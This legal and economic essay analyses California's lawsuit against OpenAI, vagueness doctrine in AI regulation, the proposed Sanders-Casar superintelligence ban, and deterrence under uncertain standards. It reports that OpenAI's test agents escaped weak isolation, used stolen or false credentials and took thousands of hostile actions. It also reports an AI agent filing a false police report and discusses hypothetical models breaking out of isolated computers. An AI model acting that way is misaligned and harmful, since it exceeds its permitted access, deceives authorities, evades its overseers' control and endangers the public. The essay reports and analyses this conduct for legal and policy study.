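The state's first claim uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which despite its name covers much more than competition between businesses. It prohibits business practices that are unlawful, fraudulent or unfair. Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, set out how Bonta uses all three categories:

- OpenAI acted unlawfully by creating a public nuisance.
- It acted fraudulently by making misleading statements about safety, and its agents did so by using stolen or false credentials.
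- It acted unfairly by developing highly capable models without safeguards that matched the risk.

The claim about misleading statements depends least on how dangerous the models were. The state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, so a judge can compare what the company promised with what it did. If OpenAI promised constant monitoring and left agents unwatched for two days, the exact chance of a disaster doesn't matter. But a company can reduce its exposure to this claim by promising less, for example by never saying that it monitors its tests.

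The unfairness claim is much more open-ended. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court called earlier definitions of "unfair" "too amorphous" and adopted a narrower one for disputes between competitors. It did not settle the test for other cases, and lower courts have disagreed about it since. Some weigh the harm of a practice against its usefulness, much as the Hand formula does. Others require a link to a policy in an existing law. OpenAI would probably prefer the second test, because few existing laws mention the training or testing of AI models.

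### Public nuisance

A traditional example of a public nuisance is a factory whose smoke makes a neighbourhood ill. California's Civil Code defines a nuisance broadly, as anything that interferes with people's enjoyment of life or property by harming health, offending the senses or obstructing the use of property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time.

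In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), a case about a San Jose street gang, the California Supreme Court narrowed this definition by holding that the interference must be both substantial and unreasonable. Interference is unreasonable if its harm outweighs the social usefulness of the conduct. Like the Hand formula, this test requires the judge to weigh competing considerations rather than check whether a risk exceeds a number.

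Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer system or an internet connection. OpenAI could reply that its agents attacked particular organisations, not the public, and that a general fear of future attacks is not a substantial interference. It could add that testing models for dangerous abilities is useful, since nobody can build safeguards against abilities they have not discovered. The state would answer that it objects to the weak isolation and monitoring, not to the tests. This seems persuasive because OpenAI could have run most of the tests in a more secure environment.

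Courts have disagreed about how far to extend nuisance law beyond smoke and noise. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was hazardous, and required them to pay towards removing it. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, because it thought nuisance law should not cover the marketing of lawful products. California's case against OpenAI is in one respect more traditional, because the state objects to something that escaped from the company's own premises, not to what customers did with a product after buying it.

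### Remedies and OpenAI's reply

California wants an injunction, an order to end the alleged nuisance, and the surrender of profits from the practices it considers illegal. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The law does not define "violation" precisely, so the total penalty is open to argument, as the duty is. The 80 losses of control would cost each defendant $200,000, and the 17,600 hostile actions would cost $44 million. If the court instead counted a million Californians who had read misleading statements, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

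OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. In a separate, broader suit, four nonprofit organisations filed Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They allege, among other things, that an AI agent sent a false report to the police in Philadelphia.

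Under a standard of reasonable care, it would not be a complete defence that every laboratory has the same problem. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a storm sank barges whose tugs had no working radio to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners provided radios at the time, but Judge Hand still found the tugs unfit for the voyage, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Common practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but a court can still find the practice inadequate. The same reasoning could apply if all the major laboratories tested their agents in leaky environments.

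On 22 November, Bonta repeated the accusations in a newsletter, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court had ruled on them by early December. Defendants in California usually have 30 days after the plaintiff serves the complaint to respond, so OpenAI's formal answer was not yet due.

### Why California did not rely on SB 53

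SB 53 contains no general duty to train or test models safely. State officials had said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold, so a claim that OpenAI had failed to report it would have been at a disadvantage from the start.

The state may have had a different claim under SB 53, which allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that breaks its own framework. The state alleges that OpenAI did not carry out the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework. But SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could have argued that its promises about monitoring covered other risks too. The general laws also offer more useful remedies, because the state wants a court to change how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53 lets it seek a fine.

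The choice fits earlier advice from California Attorney General Bonta's office that AI companies must comply with existing state law, however quickly the technology develops. General laws can cover conduct that legislators did not foresee, but developers may learn what those laws require only when a judge rules against them. This is a modest problem for an injunction, because OpenAI would know what to change before it could be punished for disobeying, but a greater one for penalties, because the company would pay for tests it ran before any court had said how secure they needed to be.

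## When a punishable offence is too vague to be lawful

A company penalized for tests it ran before any court had ruled on them may argue that the law itself is invalid. The US Constitution forbids federal and state governments to take anyone's life, liberty or property without "due process of law", and the Supreme Court has long held that a law can violate this guarantee just by being unclear. If judges find that a law does so, they declare it void for vagueness, and the government can no longer punish anyone under it.

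Courts can strike down a vague law for lack of fair notice, when ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or for inviting arbitrary enforcement, when police, prosecutors and juries have so little guidance that they can punish whomever they like. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the US Supreme Court struck down a Californian law that required people who loitered or wandered the streets to give police "credible and reliable" identification, because each officer could decide what was credible. Officers had stopped one man, Edward Lawson, about 15 times in less than two years. If an AI law simply banned "unsafe" models, a government could prosecute a company whose chief executive had criticised the president and leave equally risky rivals alone.

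### Crimes that depend on degree

A criminal law can be valid even if it depends on a matter of degree. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), officers of a turpentine and rosin trading company faced charges of restraining competition. The Supreme Court had recently ruled that only "undue" restraints were illegal, so the officers argued that nobody could know in advance where the crime began. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes replied that the law is full of cases where "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly" some matter of degree, and that the penalty for a wrong estimate could even be death.

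Holmes gave the example of an act that kills someone, which may be murder, manslaughter or an accident, depending on how dangerous it was "by common experience" in the circumstances the person knew about. On this reasoning, a jury could convict project D's managers because it thought a 1 in 100 chance of disaster was too high. But jurors have no common experience of dangerous AI training, as they do of dangerous driving.

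The Court set a limit in *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926). Oklahoma had made it a crime for companies working for the state to pay less than the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". Employers in the same area paid different rates, and it was unclear how far a locality extended. The Court held that a law is void if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess what it means and would disagree about how to apply it. It explained that the laws it had upheld mostly used words with a technical meaning familiar to the people they covered, or a settled meaning in earlier court decisions. "Superintelligence" lacks the history of court decisions that gives "reasonable care" a settled meaning.

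### More tolerance for business regulation

The Court accepts more vagueness in some laws than in others. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), it upheld an Illinois village's rule that shops needed a licence to sell goods "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Court gave several reasons for leniency. Businesses can study the law before they act, and can often ask officials what it means. Civil penalties do less damage than criminal ones if a court applies an unclear law wrongly. A law is also fairer if it punishes only people who knew what they were doing. However, courts are stricter if the law might discourage people from exercising a constitutional right, such as free speech.

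Most of these reasons favour the state when it regulates AI companies, which have lawyers and plan large training runs months ahead. A modest civil fine for failing to take reasonable care would probably survive a vagueness challenge, and California's claims against OpenAI benefit from the same leniency. Courts would be much less lenient towards a prison sentence for "unsafe" development. Developers might also argue that publishing a model is a form of speech, which would make courts stricter still.

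Under *Hoffman Estates*, a company whose own conduct is clearly illegal cannot defend itself by arguing that the law would be unclear for somebody else. E's developer therefore could not rely on the difficulty of classifying C. But the Court later made clear that a law may be void for vagueness even if it clearly covers some conduct.

### The imagined crime in *Johnson*

That ruling was *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the most important case for laws that punish risk. Federal law prohibits people with serious criminal records from possessing guns. The Armed Career Criminal Act raised the sentence for this offence from a maximum of 10 years to a minimum of 15 if the offender had three earlier convictions for violent felonies. The act counted burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives as violent felonies, along with any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical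 injury to another". The government argued that one of Samuel Johnson's earlier crimes, possessing a sawn-off shotgun, presented such a risk.

Judges had to decide the question without looking at what Johnson had actually done with the shotgun. Under earlier decisions, they had to imagine the "ordinary case" of the crime and estimate how risky that was. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court, found two faults in this procedure:

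1. **Nobody knew how to estimate the risk.** One judge might imagine a typical attempted burglar who runs away when someone shouts, and another might imagine a burglar who fights the homeowner. Scalia asked whether judges should find the typical case through statistics, surveys, expert evidence, Google or "gut instinct".
2. **Nobody knew how much risk was enough.** The four named crimes should have served as a guide, but they differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and some burglaries are hardly dangerous at all.

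The Court thought a law might survive one of these faults, but not both. It had tried four times in eight years to find a workable test, and lower courts still disagreed.

The government warned that the decision would endanger dozens of other laws that use phrases like "substantial risk" and "unreasonable risk". Scalia answered that almost all of those laws require a jury to judge what a particular person did on a particular occasion. The Court did not doubt that a law could apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to "real-world conduct", and it quoted Holmes's sentence from *Nash*. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, would have upheld the act by letting courts consider how the defendant had actually committed the earlier crime.

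Three years later, in *Sessions v. Dimaya*, the Court struck down a provision that described the risk with a different adjective but required the same procedure. The government wanted to deport James Dimaya, a lawful resident with two burglary convictions, arguing that burglary "by its nature" involved a "substantial risk" that the offender would use force. To decide this, judges again had to imagine the ordinary case of burglary.

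*Dimaya* also matters for AI companies because deportation is a civil measure. Four of the five justices in the majority applied the strict test for criminal laws because deportation is so severe. The fifth, Neil Gorsuch, thought that civil laws should generally be just as clear, since many of them now carry heavier penalties than criminal ones. If legislators made the forced dissolution of a company a civil penalty, they therefore could not count on the leniency that *Hoffman Estates* allows for civil laws.

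### Forecasts about an untested model

A prosecution over an AI project could resemble either the imagined crime in *Johnson* or the real conduct that Scalia had in mind, depending on the stage the project had reached.

Suppose D's developer has finished training its model, which broke out of an isolated computer in 30 of 100 test attempts. The developer then runs it on a poorly guarded network. A jury could consider the particular model, network and safeguards involved. It would have to judge what might have happened next, but juries already do that when they convict a drunk driver who didn't hit anyone.

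Suppose prosecutors charge the developer merely for starting the training run, before there was a model to test. Assessors thought there was a 1 in 5 chance that the model would become a skilled hacker. If it did, the chance of the accident would be 1 in 20, and otherwise negligible. Multiplying the two gives D's overall risk of 1 in 100. To check that estimate, a court would have to ask what kind of model such training usually produces and what people usually do with it. This is uncomfortably close to asking how a typical burglar behaves. The developer would face prison even if the finished model turned out to be a poor hacker.

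The state can reasonably reply that the judges in *Johnson* had to ignore the facts of the defendant's crime, whereas the forecast in this case would concern real conduct. A court could consider everything the developer knew, including the size of the run, the training data and the behaviour of smaller models. A surgeon who operates while drunk takes a real risk even if the patient recovers, and so might a company that starts a training run without adequate security.

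But this reply deals mainly with the first fault in *Johnson*. A law against "unsafe" training would still not specify how much risk made training unsafe, and estimates that might be wrong by a factor of 100 would make the question harder. The state would have a stronger legal case if it punished the company for going ahead with training after an independent risk estimate exceeded a legal limit.

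### The European test

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids governments from punishing people for something that was not a crime when they did it. The European Court of Human Rights has held that Article 7 also requires the law to be accessible and its effects foreseeable. The court looks at the nature and severity of a sanction as well as its name, so a government cannot avoid Article 7 just by calling a punitive fine administrative. Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains the same principle and applies when the EU enforces the AI Act.

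The leading case about businesses is *Cantoni v. France* (1996). Only pharmacists could sell medicines in France, and a court had convicted Michel Cantoni, a supermarket manager, of selling products such as vitamin C. Cantoni argued that the legal definition of a medicine was too vague, and French courts had disagreed about some products. The European court ruled against him. It held that a law can be foreseeable even if people need legal advice to understand it, and that professionals should take special care to assess the risks of their work. With good advice, Cantoni would have known he faced a real risk of prosecution.

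The court accepted that any definition leaves a "penumbra of doubt", provided that the law is "sufficiently clear in the large majority of cases". This differs from the American approach in *Johnson*, where a supply of clear cases could not save the law. Under *Cantoni*, a share of unclear cases as low as the 11 per cent that appliedAI found among German startups might be acceptable, while the 40 per cent in its earlier study would be harder to defend. (Both studies concerned regulatory duties, not crimes.)

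Legal advice would also help an AI developer less than it could have helped Cantoni. His lawyers could have read many decisions about which products were medicines, but there are almost no decisions about which training runs are too dangerous, so an AI lawyer's advice would often be a guess.

### xAI's challenges in California and Colorado

American courts have begun to hear vagueness claims from AI companies, so far against laws on disclosure and discrimination. California's AB 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used, covering 12 topics, such as where the data came from and whether it includes personal information. In January 2026, xAI asked a federal court to block the law. Its motion, *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), argued that developers could not tell which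 systems and datasets the law covered or how much detail they had to give. xAI added that this vagueness would invite arbitrary enforcement and push companies to reveal more than the law required.

In March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. According to the extracts in *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Bernal thought that "high-level summary" might be unclear on its own, but that the list of topics clarified it. xAI had objected that the list was incomplete. Bernal pointed out that the Ninth Circuit, the appeal court whose decisions bind federal judges in California, has upheld criteria with no list of factors, so an incomplete list is probably enough.

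xAI also complained that the law did not define "dataset", but had used the word throughout its own complaint without difficulty. Nor had it claimed that the term was ambiguous within the industry. This could matter in later cases about dangerous models. If legislators borrowed terms from companies' own safety policies, such as OpenAI's "hardened" systems, those companies would find it awkward to say that they did not understand them.

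Some of xAI's questions remained open. Bernal wanted more evidence about whether the law covered data used in "development" as well as "training". Bernal also declined to decide whether developers must describe the data behind systems they license from others, because xAI had not alleged that it had any such systems. The ruling was preliminary, so evidence could still change the result. It also concerned a duty to publish information, and a judge might be much less tolerant of incomplete criteria if a developer could go to prison for misreading them.

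xAI's other challenge was to the Colorado AI Act, which legislators passed in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions about things like jobs, loans and housing. The act required developers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination". xAI argued, among other things, that the act's central terms were too vague. Enforcement was on hold by the end of April 2026, and in May Colorado's legislators replaced the act with a narrower law before the court had ruled on that argument. The case therefore left no precedent on whether "reasonable care" is clear enough for AI developers.

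### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Courts would face a much harder case if Congress passed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", and pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules.

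The definition of superintelligence changed during September. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the sponsors' early summary covered systems that matched human abilities, but the bill as introduced requires a system to exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The bill also covers systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

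According to the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. It would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them, including inside a company. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names several of the characteristics.

| Part of the bill | What it covers | Main doubt for a court |
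|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, by performance | Systems that beat humans in most domains or tasks | Which tasks count, and which humans |
| Superintelligence, by danger | Systems able to destroy or disempower humanity | Nobody can test this directly |
| Precursor: AI research | Capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" it | Whether automating one step is enough, and how fast is "greatly" |
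| Precursor: weapons | Capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Whether to compare the model with a textbook, a search engine or nothing |
| Precursor: hacking | Capacity to get around restrictions and break into computers | How well protected the computers must be |
| Precursor: deception | Capacity to deceive humans | Whether bluffing at poker counts |
| Precursor: self-modification | Capacity to modify its own functions | Whether editing a settings file counts |
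| Pause | Systems trained with 10^25 operations or more | Mostly a matter of counting |

The performance test does not state whether to compare a model with the average adult or the best human expert, and a developer's liability can depend on that choice. Suppose a court accepts a list of 100 tasks, and a model beats the average adult on 90 of them but the best human expert on only 40. The model is superintelligent by the first comparison but not the second, so its developer could face up to 20 years in prison or no penalty, depending on which comparison the judge chose.

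The danger test comes closest to the problem in *Johnson*. A prosecutor could not test whether a model can overthrow the government by having it try, so experts would have to describe a hypothetical takeover and estimate its chances. The "could lead to" test requires another forecast, of what a trait might contribute to a later system. If prosecutors could rely on traits outside the list, the provision would closely resemble the one in *Johnson*, which also named some examples and then added a general clause about risk. The provision would be easier to defend if prosecutors had to prove one of the six listed traits.

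### The sponsors' case

Sanders and Casar believe the possible harm justifies drastic measures. According to Roll Call, Sanders compared that harm to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster or a global pandemic, and called it irresponsible to let companies build more advanced products if their own leaders admit to losing control. Casar objected that AI companies now make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk, which "is not how this works in any other industry". He also said the bill would not pause all AI and that he hoped for medical breakthroughs.

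Several current employees of AI companies also endorsed the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes one of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who supports it because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong".

Sanders and Casar compare the penalties to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. If superintelligence could kill as many people as a nuclear weapon, the comparison supports a similar sentence. It does not help much with vagueness, because a person who builds a nuclear weapon would almost certainly know it is one. The ability to deceive humans, by contrast, ranges from bluffing in a card game to hiding sabotage from an engineer.

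If superintelligence would be uncontrollable, legislators cannot study several examples before defining it precisely, as they did with worn tyres. They have to ban something earlier and easier to recognise, which is presumably why the bill lists precursors. This is a stronger reason to stop a project early than to imprison someone.

### Whether the bill already covers existing systems

*Reason* argues that the bill would outlaw models that leading laboratories use today. The bill's sponsors said in September that current models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", and the bill lists both abilities. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. *Reason* concedes that people could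 debate whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but argues that the meaning of "automate" is not in doubt in the same way.

The bill may not be too vague to be lawful, because a court could read it to cover only models that automate the whole process of AI research. A model that writes and runs experiments automates part of that process, while people may still choose the questions and judge the answers. A court would have a reason to prefer the narrower reading, since judges often narrow an unclear criminal law instead of striking it down. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), for example, the Supreme Court saved a vague fraud law by confining it to bribes and kickbacks.

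If *Reason* is right about what the bill means, fair notice is less of a problem, because developers would know that every frontier model is banned. The objection would then be that Congress had banned far too much. But the risk of arbitrary enforcement would grow. If almost every advanced model had a listed trait, nearly every developer would be breaking the law, and prosecutors could choose which ones to charge.

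Because the bill covers possession and funding, the list could also affect people who have nothing to do with frontier development, such as a university that downloaded a capable public model or a pension fund that owned shares in its developer. According to *Reason*, the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The university's managers might therefore be guilty if they suspected that the model had a listed trait and kept it without checking.

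Other critics share the sponsors' concern but reject the remedy. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) supports an AI agency and perhaps a temporary pause, but thinks the proposal goes too far. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

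The bill has little chance of passing in the current Congress and will otherwise lapse in early January 2027. Casar now wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. The September bill uses that term only once and does not define it, so a shorter bill would not necessarily be clearer. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) commented on a different federal proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, and warned that there are no accepted measures yet of recursive self-improvement or loss of control.

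### Requiring knowledge

Drafters could make the offence fairer by requiring proof that the developer knew what it was doing. US drug law shows how this can work. Chemists can change a molecule slightly to create a drug that is not on the banned list, so Congress also banned drugs that are "substantially similar" to listed ones, a vague phrase that carries long prison terms. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove that a dealer knew the drug was illegal, or knew the features that made it similar to a listed one. The Court added that this requirement reduces any vagueness.

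An AI law needs the same care in defining what the developer must know. If it is enough that D's managers know they are training a model, the word "knowingly" protects nobody. If prosecutors have to prove that the managers knew their model was "unsafe", the managers can say that they honestly disagreed with the experts. A better offence would refer to specific facts, such as knowing that the model had helped testers complete each step of a named biological attack. Companies could avoid such knowledge by not testing, so legislators would also have to address that, perhaps by making the tests compulsory.

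### Rulings before training

A developer would not have to guess whether its plans were legal if it could ask a regulator first. The US Department of Justice lets companies do this when they worry that a payment might count as foreign bribery. The company describes the planned payment, and the department has 30 days to say whether it would prosecute. Approval creates a presumption that the payment is lawful, which prosecutors can try to rebut. Companies rarely ask, partly because they have to reveal their plans to the department that might prosecute them.

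The Sanders and Casar bill includes part of such a system. Developers would have to get a charter from the new department, submit plans before development, and get final approval before releasing a model to the public. If Congress made approval a defence to prosecution, companies could settle most doubts about the listed traits before spending money on training.

Congress could go further and make it the main crime to train a model using more than 10^25 operations without a permit. A jury would then decide only how large the run was, whether the company had a permit, and whether it had kept to the permit's conditions. The department would make the vague judgement instead, and could refuse a permit because it thought a project too dangerous. A company could appeal against a refusal, and its managers would not go to prison for estimating the risk differently. The main drawback is that harmless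 projects would need permits as well.

The department could also update the list of traits. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed the Attorney General to add drugs temporarily to the banned list, even though selling them then became a crime. An AI regulator could similarly replace "greatly accelerate" with a score on a published test, but it would have to do so before the conduct it penalises. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Court threw out penalties against broadcasters because the regulator had tightened its indecency policy after the programmes aired.

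### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a set of steps that protects a company from a penalty if it follows them, even if the underlying duty is vague. Colorado's original AI Act had a weak safe harbour. If a developer met the act's more specific duties, such as giving customers certain documents, a court had to presume that the developer had used reasonable care, but the state could present evidence that it had not.

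For a frontier model, the steps might be to have an independent evaluator test for the listed traits, keep the weights on secured machines, monitor every agent during testing and stop if the evaluator finds a breach. A developer that took all these steps could not go to prison, though the regulator could still order it to stop. C's developer would know how to stay within the law even if no one had settled whether C is unsafe.

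D's developer could qualify for protection by completing every step and still be running a 1 in 100 risk of disaster, because the evaluator might not know how to test for the danger that matters. Legislators could limit this problem by withholding protection from companies that hide warning signs, and by making each list of steps expire after a year so that developers cannot rely on tests designed for an earlier generation of models.

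## How an uncertain line changes what developers do

Without a safe harbour, a developer has to decide how much to spend on safety before it knows what a court will demand. John Calfee, an economist, and Richard Craswell, a law professor, presented the standard model of this decision in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) and *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). A working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), sets out the mathematics.

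An uncertain line has two opposite effects in the model. A careless developer might escape the penalty if the court is lenient, which gives it less reason to be careful. But each extra precaution also lowers the chance of a penalty, which gives a developer near the line a reason to do more than the law will probably require. The second effect tends to outweigh the first when the uncertainty is slight, so developers take too much care, but when the uncertainty is great they take too little.

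### A worked example

Suppose a developer can buy care in units that cost $10 million each. One unit might be a better-isolated test system, and another a team that watches the AI agents at night. If it buys *x* units, the expected harm to the public, in millions of dollars, is:

360 ÷ (1 + *x*)

The expected harm is $360 million with no care, $180 million with one unit and $120 million with two. Five units is best for society because it minimizes the sum of the cost of care and the expected harm. The care then costs $50 million and leaves $60 million of expected harm, for a total of $110 million. A sixth unit would cost another $10 million and prevent less than $9 million of expected harm.

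The law imposes a step penalty of $100 million on any developer whose care is below a certain line, whether or not an accident occurs, and a court checks every developer. If everyone knows the line is at five units of care, the developer spends $50 million to reach it and avoid the $100 million penalty.

Now suppose the law says only "reasonable care". Courts draw the line at five units on average, but a particular court may draw it higher or lower. Its position follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and the standard deviation measures how uncertain it is. With a standard deviation of 1, about two-thirds of courts would draw the line between four and six units. A risk-neutral developer, meaning one that cares only about its average cost, will choose the *x* that minimises:

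10*x* + 100 × (the chance that the line is above *x*)

| Standard deviation of the line | Units of care the developer buys | Chance of the penalty | Developer's average cost | Cost of care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (everyone knows the line) | 5 | 0% | $50 million | $110 million |
| 1 | 6.7 | 5% | $71 million | $114 million |
| 3 | 7.3 | 23% | $95 million | $116 million |
| 5 | 0 | 84% | $84 million | $360 million |

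With a standard deviation of 1, a developer that bought exactly five units would have a 50 per cent chance of paying the penalty. A sixth unit costs $10 million and cuts that chance to 16 per cent, which saves $34 million in penalties on average. Each additional bit of care saves more than it costs until the developer has bought about 6.7 units.

When the line's standard deviation is 5, its possible positions are so spread out that one more unit of safety never cuts the expected penalty by more than about $8 million. Each unit costs more than it saves, so the developer buys none and risks the penalty in case the court is lenient.

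The switch between these two responses is abrupt. At a standard deviation of 3, the developer's average cost is only about $60,000 lower with 7.3 units of care than with none. At 3.1, the developer buys none. In this example, excessive care wastes $4 million to $6 million, while taking no care costs society an extra $250 million. Nobody has measured AI developers' uncertainty on this scale, so we don't know which of these mistakes a law against "unsafe" development would cause.

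Legislators could respond to great uncertainty by raising the penalty, but very severe penalties for vague offences can stop good projects as well as bad ones. With a standard deviation of 5 and a penalty of $200 million, the developer would buy 9.8 units of care instead of none, which is far better for the public though almost twice the ideal. With a penalty of $1 billion, it would buy about 15 units, and its average cost would be $173 million. If the project could earn only $150 million, the developer would abandon it. Society would then lose a project worth more than the $110 million it would cost with five units of care.

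### Moving the line or changing the penalty

One of the two remedies Calfee and Craswell consider is for legislators to move the official line so that developers who overshoot it end up at the right level. With a standard deviation of 1, the developer would choose 5 units if courts aimed at 3.3. This works only if legislators know roughly how uncertain developers are.

They can also change the size of the penalty. Calfee and Craswell's formula sets a fixed penalty equal to the harm that slightly more care would prevent, divided by the resulting drop in the chance of punishment. In this example, the penalty is about $25 million. But the formula compares five units of care only with slightly more or slightly less, and the developer can also take none. Five units would cost the developer $62.5 million on average, including the risk of the penalty, whereas no care would cost at most $25 million.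 The developer would therefore take no care, so a penalty lowered to discourage excessive care would leave the public with no protection.

A third possibility is a fine that starts at zero on the line and rises with the extra harm caused by falling below it. A developer that narrowly misses the line pays almost nothing, so it has no reason to leave a safety margin. It also pays nothing if the court is lenient. Calfee and Craswell show that under an uncertain line this kind of fine always produces too little care. With a standard deviation of 1, our developer would buy about 4.3 units. Doubling the fine would correct this, because at five units the developer has only a 50 per cent chance of paying anything.

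### Fines equal to the expected harm

A regulator could do without the line and charge every developer the expected harm from its project. The developer's total cost would then be 10*x* + 360 ÷ (1 + *x*), the same as society's, so it would buy five units. It would pay a $60 million fine even though it had taken the right amount of care. The payment works more like a tax on risk than a punishment, so a court would not have to decide whether the project was unsafe.

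The regulator will often misestimate the harm. Suppose it is equally likely to set the fine 50 per cent too high or 50 per cent too low. At five units of care, the developer pays either $90 million or $30 million, and the average is still $60 million. The average fine is also unchanged at every other level of care, so a risk-neutral developer still buys five units. With a step penalty, by contrast, uncertainty changed the developer's choice even though the line was right on average.

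But the errors have to average out to zero in dollars. If an estimate of AI risk is equally likely to be 100 times too high or 100 times too low, the average fine would be about 50 times the expected harm, and the developer would take 41 units of care. A regulator using such rough estimates would have to correct for this bias before setting the fine.

Most AI laws cap fines in some form, and a cap can ruin the scheme. If the cap is $30 million, the developer would have to buy 11 units of care before its fine fell to that level. Buying fewer would save it nothing, so it buys none and pays the $30 million. A $100 million cap also fails, although the developer would owe only $60 million at five units. Those units cost another $50 million, for a total of $110 million, so the cap has to be above $110 million to make buying them cheaper than paying the maximum fine.

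A step penalty does better here if the line is clear. It only has to exceed the $50 million cost of care, because a developer that complies pays nothing beyond that. Legislators who are unwilling to set high fines therefore have a good reason to write precise rules.

### Marginal deterrence

A penalty should also give people who break the law a reason not to do more harm. Economists call this marginal deterrence, and the best-known account is Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974, first published in 1970). Stigler argues that if the state executes people for minor assault as well as murder, someone who has committed the assault has nothing more to lose by killing the victim. Similarly, a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000.

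A step penalty has this weakness even when everyone knows where the line is. Suppose a second developer has older systems, and each unit of care costs it $25 million instead of $10 million. Reaching the line at five units would cost $125 million, so it prefers to pay the $100 million penalty. It then has no reason to buy any care, and the expected harm stays at $360 million. Under an uncapped fine equal to the expected harm, it would buy 2.8 units and the expected harm would fall to $95 million. Because care is so expensive for this developer, 2.8 units is also the best level for society.

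The "corporate death penalty" in the Sanders and Casar bill raises the same difficulty. If a company expected a court to dissolve it because its model had one banned trait, it would have little to lose by adding a second or hiding the first. Prison terms could still vary with how serious the offence was, so the managers might be more cautious than the company.

Stigler also warns that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because it narrows the gap between the punishment the innocent can expect and the punishment the guilty can expect. In the example, with a standard deviation of 5, a developer that takes the ideal amount of care faces a 50 per cent chance of the penalty, compared with 84 per cent for one that takes none. Taking the ideal five units of care costs $50 million but saves only $34 million in expected penalties.

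### Developers that cannot pay

So far we have assumed that the developer can always pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and firms that can't pay for all the harm they cause, which lawyers call being judgment-proof. A company that would go bankrupt long before fully compensating its victims has less reason to prevent an accident.

Suppose the developer pays only if an accident happens, and the accident would do $36 billion of damage. With no care, the chance of an accident is 1 in 100, the same as project D's. With *x* units of care, the chance is 1 in 100 divided by (1 + *x*), so the expected harm at each level of care is the same as before. If we ignore that spending on care reduces its assets, a developer with $36 billion would buy five units. One with $9 billion would buy two, because it could never pay more than a quarter of the damage. One with $1 billion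 would buy none. A larger company can also limit its losses by running a dangerous project in a subsidiary that owns very little.

Some accidents would cause more damage than any company could pay for. At the earlier value of $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths would be a loss of $1 trillion. Raising the maximum fine has no further effect once it exceeds what the developer owns. Legislators could make developers buy insurance or set money aside before training, but for the largest disasters the state would have to prevent the accident instead of relying on the threat of making the developer pay afterwards.

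### Low detection and targeted enforcement

The state also has to discover the violation. If everyone knows the line but the regulator catches only one violator in four, the expected penalty falls from $100 million to $25 million, and the developer saves money by spending nothing on care. The traditional remedy is to divide the penalty by the chance of punishment, which here gives $400 million.

Calfee and Craswell found that setting the penalty at the harm divided by the chance of punishment can make developers too cautious if careful developers are less likely to be punished than careless ones, since that difference already encourages care. Craswell's *Deterrence and Damages* (1999) examines this remedy under several systems of penalties and concludes that the best penalty is often lower or higher than that amount.

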